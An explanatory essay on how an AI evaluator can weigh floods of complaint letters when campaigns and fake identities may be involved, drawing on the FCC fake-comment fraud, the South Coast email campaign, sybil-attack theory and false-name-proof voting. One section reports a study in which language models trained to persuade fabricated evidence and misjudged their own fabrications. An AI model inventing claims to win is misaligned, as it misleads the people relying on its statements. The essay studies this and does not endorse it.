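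About 9.3 million fake comments opposed the repeal and 8.5 million supported it, so the fakes slightly favoured the side that the industry was paying to defeat. A count of comments for and against would mostly have measured how many fakes each side had submitted. The FCC repealed the rules that December by three votes to two, along party lines. Its officials maintained that the substance of comments matters and the number does not, so the case doesn't show that the fakes changed the outcome.

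### How the firms invented consent

The industry campaign was supposed to recruit real people through lead generators, businesses that collect consumers' contact details and sell them. Nearly 80% of the campaign's comments were to come through co-registration, in which a website offers people a reward for their personal information and shows them other requests alongside the offer. Law & Crime, which quotes the attorney general's report at length, describes offers ranging from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products. Next to these, the campaign would ask people to join the opposition to net neutrality. The remaining comments were to come from online advertisements.

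Even if everyone had followed this plan, the comments would have been weak evidence of what people thought, since some would have ticked a box just while trying to get a cheap film. But nearly all the lead generators, instead of asking people, copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to comment.

BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake Comments* describes one chain of contractors, in which Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small Californian advertising firm. The advertising firm claimed that its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments filed in their names, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names from records that a hacker had stolen and put online in 2016, and had taken most of the remaining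 100,000 or so from a batch it had supplied for a different FCC consultation a year earlier.

A few firms accounted for most of the fraud. Insurance Journal (2023) attributes about 4.8 million comments to one company, Fluent, and Fox Business' *'Secret campaign' used thousands of New Yorkers' identities without consent to influence* reports that two others, LCX and Lead ID, each fabricated 1.5 million responses. Six firms paid about $5 million in settlements. The broadband companies paid nothing, because investigators found no evidence that they knew directly about the fraud. The investigators did criticise the campaign's organisers for ignoring red flags and for paying "dubious vendors for volume rather than quality" (quoted in Williams, 2021, *Millions of fake comments give a glimpse of the telecom industry's dark lobbying machine*).

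An AI evaluator that received a batch of letters from a campaign group would therefore do better to ask who collected the letters, whether the collector's pay depended on how many there were, and whether anyone had since contacted the people named. Asking whether the group believed the letters were real would reveal little, because the group could sincerely say yes even if they were fake.

### How journalists and investigators found the fakes

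Some fakes were obvious. Sarah Reeves, from Oregon, found a comment in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before it was posted, and another in her own name that contradicted her view. Some comments opposing net neutrality were signed "Boba Fett" and "Luke Skywalker". But a few absurd names can turn up in any large batch of online forms, as one of the firms involved argued in its defence.

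*The New Way To Hack Democracy*, a 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation, reports stronger evidence. The FCC let organisers upload comments in bulk, and its records showed who uploaded many of them. Reporters checked large samples of the email addresses on Have I Been Pwned, a site that identifies which data breaches an address has appeared in. In one group of 1.9 million comments uploaded by the political consultancy Media Bridge, 94% of the addresses appeared in the same breach. No other major uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50%.

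Media Bridge denied any fraud and replied that a high match rate was a sign of validity, since most Americans' details appear in some breached database. A match with any breach would be little evidence of fraud, because real commenters and stolen identities would both match at high rates, making the likelihood ratio close to 1. But the reporters found a 94% match with one particular breach, which is far more probable if somebody copied the file. They also checked 100 comments at random and found names and street addresses written just as they were in the stolen records, including one address with underscores instead of spaces.

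Most of the remaining 6% had a different origin. Of the names and addresses on about 100,000 comments on an earlier proposal about television set-top boxes, 99.9% reappeared in the net-neutrality consultation. To do this honestly, a firm would have had to persuade practically all of the same people to comment on another subject a year later.

The data scientist Jeff Kao instead grouped comments with similar wording and found 1.3 million that a program had apparently built from one template, swapping words to make each look individual. Duplicates alone were poor evidence of fraud. Fortune (2017) reports that Kao found more than 17 million duplicate or near-duplicate comments, many of them from legitimate campaigns that give real people a standard letter to send. An evaluator that deleted every repeated text would remove the student's millions of comments, but also those of people who had agreed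 with a form letter and signed it.

Among the comments that seemed neither duplicated nor prewritten, Kao estimated that 99.7% wanted to keep the rules. This isn't a measure of public opinion either, because the comedian John Oliver had urged his television audience to comment, and people who write their own letter to a regulator are unusual. Williams reports that 75% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats opposed the repeal. Those figures are probably a better guide to how common that view was than anything in the 22 million comments.

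### From fake opinions to fake injuries

Most of the FCC comments expressed opinions about a policy, and few claimed that it had harmed the writer, so the case applies only partly to reports of harm.

Inventing an opinion is easier than inventing a report of harm because anybody might hold an opinion, so a forger can use any name from a marketing list. A false report that somebody lost her flat because she missed an appointment has to be about a person whose payment actually stopped, at least if the evaluator can check. Suppose the rule stopped payments to 8,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. A forger who copied 400 adults' names at random would expect 400 × 8,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.064 of them to be on the agency's list of people whose payments stopped. Comparing the names with that list would expose virtually the whole batch.

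This protection disappears when reports are anonymous, or when the forger has a list of the right people. Someone might steal such a list, and the benefits agency already has one. If the agency sent the evaluator many forged letters expressing satisfaction, every name would pass the check. The people named could still deny writing the letters, as Sarah Reeves did, but only if somebody asked them or they saw the letters themselves.

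A made-up report of harm also does more damage than a made-up opinion. An official can judge the argument that net neutrality discourages investment on its merits, even if the citizen who submitted it was invented, but "I lost my flat" is worthless as evidence if nobody lost a flat.

The 2017 price is harder to apply to the benefits example because it was for copied names attached to boilerplate or crude variations on it. At 49 cents each, the example's 400 hardship letters would cost $196, but 400 distinct and believable accounts of hardship would have needed a writer. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken 100 hours to write, and 20,000 would have taken 5,000 hours.

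### The South Coast emails

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted seven to five to reject a plan to shift households away from gas appliances. Manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid fees starting at $100 for a new gas furnace and $50 for a new gas water heater. The district estimated that the rules would avert nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. The board normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this plan before the vote. They were sent through CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy.

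The fullest account is a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The headline overstates what the reporters found, because they could not establish how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick did not answer their repeated requests for comment. Its website advertises AI help with writing customised letters instead of the repetitive ones that such campaigns usually send.

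The volume made staff suspicious. The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the apparent senders to ask whether they had submitted a comment or authorised someone else to. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about theirs.

Three out of five is 60%, but it would be a mistake to conclude that 60% of the emails were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random draw from all the senders, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15% to 95%. And they were not a random draw, since most of the people contacted never answered. Take an invented sample of 200 senders:

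- In one version, only 4 never authorised an email. Three of those are annoyed enough to reply, while just 2 of the 196 genuine senders bother. The unauthorised share is 2%.
- In another, 180 never authorised an email, but nearly all of them take the district's message for spam and 3 reply. Two of the 20 genuine senders reply as well. The unauthorised share is 90%.

Both versions would produce the same five replies. Still, at least three people disowned messages sent in their names, which is a good reason to investigate further, although some of them may have clicked on an advert and forgotten about it. The two confirmations are also limited evidence, because a person can authorise an email without writing or even reading it. The district said it had received too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion.

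The campaign's organisers say it was genuine outreach to real people. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the trade publication *Campaigns & Elections* that his company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. Twenty thousand messages would then be a response rate of about 4%, which is at least possible, unlike Media Bridge's 99.9%. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it had educated residents about the rules' high cost and made it easy for them to contact board members. He did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

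People also disagree about whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the reporters that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink called them one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and many of the roughly 250 people at the meeting were worried about costs. Two switched votes would have reversed the result, so even a modest influence could have decided it, but nobody has shown that the emails influenced the vote.

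Similar campaigns are appearing elsewhere. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, pointed to CiviClick emails backing a gas pipeline expansion in North Carolina. He also described a San Francisco Bay Area campaign that uses Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, to send letters about air-quality rules.

### What language models changed

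*Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier's 2021 piece about the New York investigation, argued that the FCC fakes were discovered because they were relatively crude, and that AI was making it possible to generate genuine-seeming comments at scale. The template that Kao found in the 2017 comments was crude in that a program had only replaced individual words, so a great many supposedly separate citizens objected to "a exploitation of the open Internet", with the same grammatical mistake. Once Kao had grouped the comments by wording, the common template was easy to see.

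A language model can change the template as well. Asked for 400 letters about stopped payments, it can open one with the rent, another with the bus that didn't come and a third with an angry remark about a caseworker, and give each writer a different vocabulary and standard of spelling. A short computing job replaces the hundred hours of writing, and a search for duplicates will find nothing.

Better prose doesn't hide everything, however, because several of the clues in these cases had nothing to do with prose:

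| Clue | Does varied wording hide it? |
|---|---|
| Identical texts | Yes |
| One template with words swapped | Yes |
| Contact details that match a single stolen file | No |
| The same names in an unrelated consultation | No |
| Messages signed as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. | No |
| Named people who deny having written | No |

(The odd hours come from a 2017 letter campaign to Texas legislators, which BuzzFeed News also examined. A more careful forger could fix the timing in a few minutes.)

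Language models also make personal detail easy to invent, which matters more for reports of harm than it did for opinions about broadband. Readers tend to trust a letter that includes the date of the missed appointment, the name of the street and what the landlord said on the stairs. This used to be reasonable, because a forger producing thousands of letters did not have time to invent such things for each one. Suppose 80% of genuine letters contain this much detail and only 5% of mass-produced ones do. The detail then has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the letter being genuine. If a model puts it into 80% of invented letters as well, the ratio falls to 1, and the detail is useful only if the evaluator can check it, for example by asking the landlord.

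Neither the FCC case nor the South Coast case shows anyone mass-producing invented injuries in this way. The FCC fakes were mostly opinions, and it is still unclear who wrote the South Coast emails. But someone who already has a list of names and a way to submit comments would only need to ask the model for letters describing injuries instead of opinions.

### AI-assisted complaints from real people

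A claimant who writes poor English might describe her stopped payment to a chatbot, check the draft and send it. Her letter is an AI-assisted report, meaning one by a real person who drafted it partly or wholly with a language model. If a campaigner asks the same chatbot for a letter from a claimant who doesn't exist, that letter is a fabrication. The two letters could be almost identical in style, and software that correctly recognised AI-written text would flag both, but this would not show whether a payment had stopped.

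The effects of easier drafting may show up at complaint bodies, because people have to explain their complaints to them in writing. The Legal Ombudsman handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. Its *2025/26 annual complaints data and insight* reports 14,259 new complaints in the year to March 2026, up 37% on the year before. Chatbots may well have contributed to the rise, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they can help with a complaint about any kind of lawyer and the growth was concentrated in one area. Residential conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling homes, accounted for 886 of the 1,209 additional complaints that the Ombudsman accepted, while complaints about other property work fell by 13%. The Ombudsman attributes the conveyancing rise mainly to delays, poor communication and problems with registration after completion.

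If easier drafting had brought in many baseless complaints, the share with merit should have dropped. Of the 8,199 complaints the Ombudsman resolved, it assessed about 2,300 for poor service and found evidence of it in 72% of those. It settled about half of all cases early, so 72% isn't the share of all complainants who were right, but it is hard to reconcile with a large number of invented complaints.

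The numbers look most suspicious in immigration and asylum, where accepted complaints rose by 49% and the share with evidence of poor service fell by eight percentage points, to 70%. But the Ombudsman's figures imply that it assessed only about 56 such complaints, so eight points is four or five cases. A slightly different mix of clients could easily explain that.

Honest complaints can overwhelm an institution too. The Ombudsman received 37% more complaints than in the previous year but resolved 1% fewer. An evaluator that reads by machine may keep up with the reading more easily, but if it has to telephone landlords or request bank statements, a large number of letters will strain it whether they are true or false.

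### When the drafting tool adds the detail

An AI-assisted report can also be partly false without the claimant intending it. Suppose a claimant tells a drafting tool that her payment stopped in March, that she borrowed from her sister and that she fell behind on the rent. The tool returns a moving letter that adds the claim that her children go to bed hungry. She sends it because she is tired and the letter is good and mostly true.

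A tool is more likely to do this if its developers have trained it to win. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of training in simulated criminal trials. The trials were based on 1,221 cases heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor made three arguments of about 500 words each, and after each one the juror gave a probability for conviction. The researchers then trained the prosecutor with reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's behaviour toward whatever scores higher. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the score was how far the juror's probability had moved toward conviction.

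Because the evidence was fixed, fabrications were easy to identify. Another language model counted the factual claims that the list of evidence did not support. When the juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, the prosecutor made about one fabricated claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 rounds of training. It also became much more persuasive. The average shift in the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models tested, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The prosecutor was never told to lie, and its standard instructions asked it to be honest about what it presented.

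The inventions can be mundane. The researchers asked a model to check one about an 1804 murder case, in which rumours of a ghost had frightened the London district of Hammersmith. The invented detail was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. A claimant skimming a draft could easily miss a sentence like that because it merely fills a gap in the story.

The tool may not catch fabrications in its own draft. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims the models had fabricated were accurate, the models labelled some of them as true, and did so more often after training. They did worse when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked outside it. Some fabrications were therefore errors that the models failed to detect, which Wei and colleagues distinguish from deception. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but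 they used misaligned strategies, the researchers' term for distortion and coercion, about as often as before.

Penalising those strategies directly worked better, cutting the number per trial by roughly 55%, though more of the drop came from coercion than from distortion. The penalised models also gained much less persuasive power, so a company selling a complaint-writing tool on its success rate would have a commercial reason to skip the penalty.

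These were small models arguing before a simulated juror about very old crimes, and the researchers did not test whether larger models change in the same way, so the figure of six inventions per trial can't be used to estimate how many a complaint-writing tool would add to a letter. The most worrying result for an evaluator concerns the sceptical juror. By the end of training, false information appeared in nearly all trials before that juror, who began at 10%, compared with 73% of trials before a juror who began undecided. If that pattern holds more widely, developers who trained their tools against an evaluator that distrusted claimants would get tools that produced more false statements, and claimants who had told those tools the truth would be caught with false statements in their letters.

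The same tool could also add similar invented details to many letters. Suppose 300 real claimants used a tool that tended to add a claim about hungry children whenever someone mentioned rent arrears. The evaluator might then find 120 letters describing children who had missed meals. All 300 people would pass an identity check, and all 300 payments would really have stopped. But the 120 accounts would not be independent, and possibly none of those claimants had told the tool that a child went hungry.

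## When more reports stop being more evidence

Agreement among many claimants is often good evidence, because any one of them might be mistaken but they seem unlikely to all make the same mistake. The 120 letters about hungry children would impress most readers for this reason, but the reasoning fails when one drafting tool may have supplied the same detail to all of them.

### Why agreement is usually persuasive

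The argument that many agreeing reports prove more than one has three premises:

1. Each report is at least somewhat reliable, meaning that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.
2. The reports are independent.
3. Each report comes from a different person.

Go back to the evaluator with a prior of 0.2, which expected a hardship letter in any given week with probability 0.6 if hardship was widespread and 0.2 if it wasn't. Suppose a letter arrives in each of ten weeks. If the letters are independent, the weekly probabilities multiply:

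- if the claim is true: 0.6^10 ≈ 0.006
- if the claim is false: 0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001
- likelihood ratio of all ten letters: 3^10 = 59,049

Ten letters, each fairly weak evidence on its own, together raise the odds from 0.25 to about 14,762, a probability above 0.9999.

Philosophers disagree about whether the first premise is necessary. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, describes a dispute between C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour. Lewis held that agreement can only amplify credibility that witnesses already have. BonJour thought that enough agreement between independent witnesses would make them believable even if none had any credibility to begin with. Olsson sides with Lewis, and the arithmetic supports him. A report with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio of ten such independent reports is still 1. There may be an exception when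 witnesses agree on incidental details, as two claimants might if both happened to mention that the lift at the benefits office was broken. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Synthese, 2014) argues that such results don't apply in these cases.

The second premise is that the reports are independent, which in Olsson's definition means that each is directly influenced only by the fact it reports. Two honest letters about the same rule can still be independent, even though both are more likely if the rule is cruel. An organiser who collects letters breaks independence, and so does a newspaper article that prompts fifty people to write in the same week.

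Lewis thought it essential that witnesses report independently. Otherwise, he wrote, unreliable witnesses would serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement" (quoted by Olsson).

Independence matters most when the agreement is very specific. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann treat coherence as a property of a set of information that, other things being equal, raises our confidence in the set when its sources are independent and partially reliable. In Olsson's example of a robbery, two witnesses who both name Steve agree more strikingly than two who both say it was Steve, Martin or David, although each pair agrees completely.

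Suppose three claimants all name the same postal depot, out of 20, as the one that delayed their appointment letters. If one depot did delay the letters, three honest claimants would all name it. Three people who invented the delay separately and chose depots at random would all name the same one with probability 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. The agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 400 in favour of honesty. But if an organiser told all three which depot to name, they would agree whether or not there had been a delay, so the ratio would be 1.

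### A ceiling on what a batch can prove

Now suppose a campaign might have produced the whole batch. Let e be the probability that a campaign would produce a batch like this one whether or not the hardship is widespread. The probability of the batch arriving is then at least e if the hardship isn't widespread, and at most 1 if it is. So the likelihood ratio of the whole batch is at most 1/e.

With e = 0.05, the letters can multiply the evaluator's odds by at most 20, from 0.25 to 5, so its probability can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.83. This limit holds for ten letters or ten thousand, as long as a campaign would still have a 5% chance of producing them.

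The table shows how quickly the evaluator reaches the ceiling. It uses the most favourable case, in which widespread hardship would be certain to produce as many letters as the evaluator receives. Each letter would have a ratio of 3 if a campaign were impossible.

| Letters | Probability of widespread hardship if no campaign is possible | Probability if e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
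| 2 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.83 |

The first three letters do most of the work, and after the fifth there is almost nothing left to gain from volume.

The true ratio can be far below the ceiling. In the example of the ten weekly letters, a letter in every one of ten weeks was unlikely even if the hardship was widespread, with a probability of about 0.6%. A campaign with a 5% chance of sending all ten is a much likelier explanation. The ratio becomes:

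(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0000001) ≈ 1.11

The evaluator's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Without the possibility of a campaign, the same ten letters had taken it above 0.9999.

The value of e should fall as the batch grows if each extra report takes the organiser substantial work or money. Forging 400 persecution histories with altered documents, for example, is much harder than forging four. But at the 49 cents a comment that the broadband industry paid in 2017, going from 400 comments to 10,000 would add less than $5,000, so e would hardly fall if the organiser had that kind of money. Language models bring personal accounts of harm closer to the second case by making each extra account easier to fabricate.

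An evaluator that has reached the ceiling should therefore stop collecting letters of the same kind, which cannot lower e, and look for evidence that can. If it could establish that a campaign had only a 1% chance of producing this batch, the ceiling would rise to 100 and the highest possible probability to 0.96. Evidence of who collected the letters could establish this, as could payment records that a forger would have had trouble obtaining.

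(Estimating e is difficult, and an evaluator that guesses too high will discount real victims. But multiplying the ratios as if the letters were independent also makes an assumption about e, namely that it is practically zero.)

### How many sources 400 letters amount to

The ceiling applies when a campaign might have produced all the reports. Often the influence is milder, as when claimants read the same leaflet or talk to the same adviser, and their accounts become more alike without anyone inventing anything. Olsson thinks that if one report slightly influences another, their agreement provides weaker support, but still some. He also cites Alvin Goldman's proof that witnesses who merely copy other witnesses add no support.

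A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much is lost. Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate how many weeks claimants went without money, and averages the figures in n letters. Each letter's figure has some error, with variance s². If the errors are independent, the average has variance s²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. To find the number of independent letters that would give an equally precise average, set this equal to s²/m and solve for m:

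m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 400 letters and r = 0.1, m = 400 / 40.9, or about 9.8, so the letters are about as informative as ten independent ones.

| Letters | Effective number if r = 0.01 | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 80 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

If r is the correlation between letters, the effective number of independent letters never exceeds 1/r, no matter how many arrive. Even at a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by reading the letters, 20,000 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent ones.

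Knowing how the letters are grouped therefore helps a great deal. Suppose 400 letters come from 40 unconnected advice centres, ten from each. Letters from the same centre have a correlation of 0.5, because the same adviser helped with all of them, and letters from different centres are uncorrelated. Each centre's ten letters count as 1.8 independent letters, so all 400 count as about 73. That is over seven times as much as 400 letters from a single campaign with a correlation of only 0.1. An evaluator can make this adjustment only if it has a record of where each letter came from.

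The formula behind the "ten effective sources" describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't justify multiplying ten ratios of 3 to get 59,049. Different situations can produce the same correlation. Every claimant might have relied slightly on the same leaflet, or there might be a 10% chance that all 400 letters repeat a figure one person made up and a 90% chance that they are entirely independent. Both give r = 0.1. In the second case, if that person would have sent the letters whatever the facts were, e is also 0.1, and the ratio for the whole batch can't exceed 10.

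### One person with many names

The third premise, that each report comes from a different person, is much harder to establish than it sounds. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper about computer networks, explains why. Many networks protect a file by storing copies on several computers, so that one hostile computer can't destroy it. This protection can fail if one machine poses as many, because that machine may end up holding all the copies. Douceur, who named this the sybil attack, asked how a participant could tell that two strangers on a network were distinct when it knew them only through their messages.

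He considered three ways: a trusted authority could certify them, the participant could test them itself, or the participant could accept strangers whom others vouch for. He then proved that testing and vouching have severe limits.

A test of whether identities belong to different participants has to demand something that one attacker could not supply for two identities at once, such as the solution to a hard computational puzzle within a time limit. But the weakest honest participant must also be able to solve the puzzle, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's resources can pass as a thousand participants. The tester must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass under one name, then reuse the same resources to pass under any number of others.

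Vouching fails once attackers control enough accepted identities. If five vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, five false identities can admit an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can exploit honest vouchers who don't coordinate when they test newcomers. If there are 1,000 honest vouchers, the attacker could divide them into 200 groups of five and present a different false identity to each group, so that all 200 identities would have five honest vouchers.

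The same difficulties arise with letters. A request for a page of personal detail is a kind of puzzle. It has to be easy enough for a claimant who has little education and has had a bad week, so a person with a language model can solve it thousands of times in an afternoon. If the consultation stays open for six weeks, that person can submit more letters every day. If the evaluator asks claimants to confirm each other's stories, a forger can invent claimants who confirm one another.

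Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing. He offered no method by which an authority could make sure that each person had only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the most common solution, but notes that in practice somebody has to do it manually or in person, which can be expensive. In the benefits example, the obvious authority is the agency, because it has the list of people whose payments stopped. It is also the party whose rule is on trial. (Proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is one distinct human being, is an attempt to do this job without revealing the holder's name.)

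Douceur's proofs apply to strangers known only through their messages, so they rule out solving the problem by reading the letters more cleverly. They don't make the task impossible for an evaluator that can also telephone a landlord or visit an address. But even a perfect identity check would establish only the third premise. For example, the Xinjiang videos showed thousands of distinct people reciting the same script.

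### Why no way of counting heads is safe

If an evaluator can't stop people from submitting several reports, it may be able to count the reports in a way that gives nobody a reason to submit more than one. Economists and computer scientists have studied this possibility, beginning with auctions.

In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding honestly under one name. Suppose two items are for sale. Alice values each at $7, or $14 for both, and Bob will pay $12 but only for the pair. In a well-known type of auction, each winner pays what the other bidders lose because she took part. Alice wins both items and pays $12, the value Bob loses by not getting them. Without false names, bidding honestly is her best strategy. But if she enters as two people who each bid $7 for one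 item, each pays only $12 − $7 = $5, and she gets the same items for $10. Yokoo and his colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction for bundles of goods can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most.

The result for voting is bleaker. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, studied rules that treat all votes alike and all alternatives alike, and that may use chance. He calls a rule anonymity-proof if nobody ever gains by staying away or by casting extra votes. The rules that qualify are exactly those that work as follows. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an alternative at random. Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that one wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides.

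If the only choices are to condemn or clear the benefits rule, the most responsive system of this kind follows a unanimous vote and otherwise tosses a coin. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) points out that even with 100 voters on one side and one on the other, each side wins half the time. Four hundred letters condemning the rule and one favorable letter from somebody at the agency would therefore leave the decision to a coin toss.

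A more sophisticated formula, such as requiring a two-thirds majority or weighting each side by the square root of its number of letters, does not remove the incentive to send extra letters. Whenever extra letters can change the result, somebody will sometimes gain by sending them, and Conitzer assumes that sending them is free.

Those assumptions are strong, and relaxing them helps. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) supposes that everyone's first vote is free, each extra vote costs c, and getting the preferred outcome is worth 1. The best false-name-proof system is a weighted lottery. As long as both sides have at least one vote, the leading side wins with probability 1/2 + c × (its lead), up to a maximum of 1. With c = 0.15, a side that leads by five votes to two wins with probability 0.95. An extra vote costs 0.15 and raises the probability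 of winning by at most 0.15, so nobody gains by casting one. In a large population a close result is unlikely, so the lottery almost always picks the side that the honest majority favours.

Unfortunately, c is the cost of a false report relative to the stakes, so it can be tiny. If a favourable verdict is worth £1 million to a company and a false report costs it 50p, c is 0.0000005. A lead of 400 reports would then raise a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to only 0.5002, and it would take a lead of a million to guarantee a win. Wagman and Conitzer also show that much of the gain is lost when allies can split the cost of extra votes. The best available lottery then gives a side that leads by five to two only a 0.66 chance of winning. With c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of people preferring each side, that lottery goes against the majority at least 40% of the time as the population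 grows.

Identity checks work better, and the evaluator need not check everyone. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* examines how many identities a system has to verify to remove the incentive for false names. Conitzer and Yokoo give the example of a majority vote. If 400 letters condemn the rule and 30 defend it, the evaluator asks 31 of the 400 writers to identify themselves. If all 31 are real and distinct, that side has more real people than the other side could have, and it wins. If some don't reply, the evaluator discards their letters and starts again with those that remain. This removes any reason to invent supporters, but it doesn't deal with stolen identities or with real people who lend their names. Both occurred or may have occurred in the campaigns of 2017 and 2025.

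These theorems are about votes, which express preferences. An evaluator can instead treat letters as reports of events that either happened or didn't. The theorems apply only to the extent that the evaluator's verdict depends on how many people are on each side. An evaluator can also drop Conitzer's requirement to treat the alternatives alike, for instance by condemning the rule if it receives at least one report of ruin. Nobody would then gain by sending a second report. But a single false report would also be enough to condemn the rule, so the evaluator would have to find out whether the ruin really happened.

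### What one confirmed case can prove

A single case can refute some claims. Suppose the agency defends its rule by saying that nobody has ever lost a home because of it. If the evaluator confirms that one claimant did, the defence is false, and ten thousand honest letters from people who kept their homes don't change that.

Selection does no harm when an evaluator only wants to know whether ruin ever happened. The claimants' group that forwarded only its ten stories of ruin would help such an evaluator, because it had already searched for cases, though it would mislead one that wanted to know how common ruin was. The group's motives don't matter either, provided the evaluator can check the case against evidence the group did not control.

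Confirmation is important because even a large number of unconfirmed letters may not show that a single case exists. If 400 letters each have an independent 2% chance of being true, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.98^400, or about 0.9997. But suppose one person submitted the whole batch, and there is a 2% chance that he collected real letters and a 98% chance that he invented them all. Each letter still has a 2% chance of being true, but the probability that at least one is true is now only 2%. An evaluator would learn more by confirming one letter than by receiving another 4,000 unconfirmed ones.

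Prevalence also depends on the people who didn't write, so honest reports from volunteers can establish only a minimum. If the evaluator has confirmed serious hardship in 400 of 8,000 cases, the prevalence is at least 5%, but it could be close to 100% if most sufferers were too ill or frightened to write.

Sometimes a floor is enough. With the threshold for "wide scale" at a tenth, 800 confirmed cases out of 8,000 would prove the claim without any estimate of the rate. With 200,000 stopped payments it would need 20,000 confirmed cases, which is hardly practical. A random sample would be far cheaper. If the evaluator drew 200 people at random, all of them answered accurately, and 30 had suffered serious hardship, it would estimate the prevalence at 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. (In practice many people wouldn't answer, and those who suffered most might be the hardest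 to reach.)

### When real victims coordinate

An evaluator that treats coordination as a sign of fraud will distrust real victims, who often have sensible reasons to coordinate. Tenants of the same landlord form an association, and patients harmed by the same device share a lawyer. They write in the same month because someone told them an inquiry had opened, and they use the same phrases because an adviser explained which facts mattered.

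The objection is right that correlation isn't in itself evidence of fraud. Suppose 80% of genuine batches of this size show signs of coordination, and 90% of fraudulent ones do. Finding such signs then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 in favour of fraud. An evaluator that had put the probability of fraud at 10% should raise it to about 11%.

Coordination can even support the claim of harm. The ceiling of 1/e depends on the assumption that a campaign is equally likely whether or not the hardship is widespread. That is reasonable for a company that wants a particular verdict, but not for an association of claimants, which will find it much easier to recruit members when many people are suffering. Suppose such an association would form and send a batch of letters with probability 0.6 if the hardship is widespread and 0.05 if it isn't. The batch is then 12 times as likely to arrive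 if the hardship is widespread, so its arrival raises the evaluator's probability from 0.2 to 0.75, even if a single campaign produced every letter.

Correlation between the letters does change how much their number adds as evidence. An evaluator can believe every member of the association and still decline to count 400 letters as 400 separate pieces of evidence about people outside it. Trusting each writer's own story less because the writers know each other is a separate judgement and needs its own evidence.

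What the writers coordinated also matters. An association that tells its members about an inquiry influences whether they write. If it leaves them to describe events in their own words, agreement between their accounts can still be strong evidence of what happened, because they had no opportunity to borrow details from each other. If it circulates a model letter with the details already filled in, agreement on those details is very weak evidence. A claimant's account from before she met the others, such as a text message to her sister or a note in her doctor's file, is especially valuable.

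Similar wording doesn't reliably show which of these happened. Four hundred people who lived under the same rule will describe similar things because similar things happened to them. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source. If the rule took effect in June and 150 letter writers give the date as April, they probably got it from the same place, since independent mistakes would likely vary. But that source might be a misprinted leaflet, and the shared mistake doesn't show whether the writers' payments stopped.

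The evaluator also cannot insist on reports from people who have never been in contact with each other. Such reports are excellent evidence, but they are easiest to obtain when the harm is scattered and the victims are free to speak. An employer who forbids staff to discuss their treatment, or an offender who keeps victims apart, may prevent both the contact and the complaints.

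## How language models respond to claims of harm

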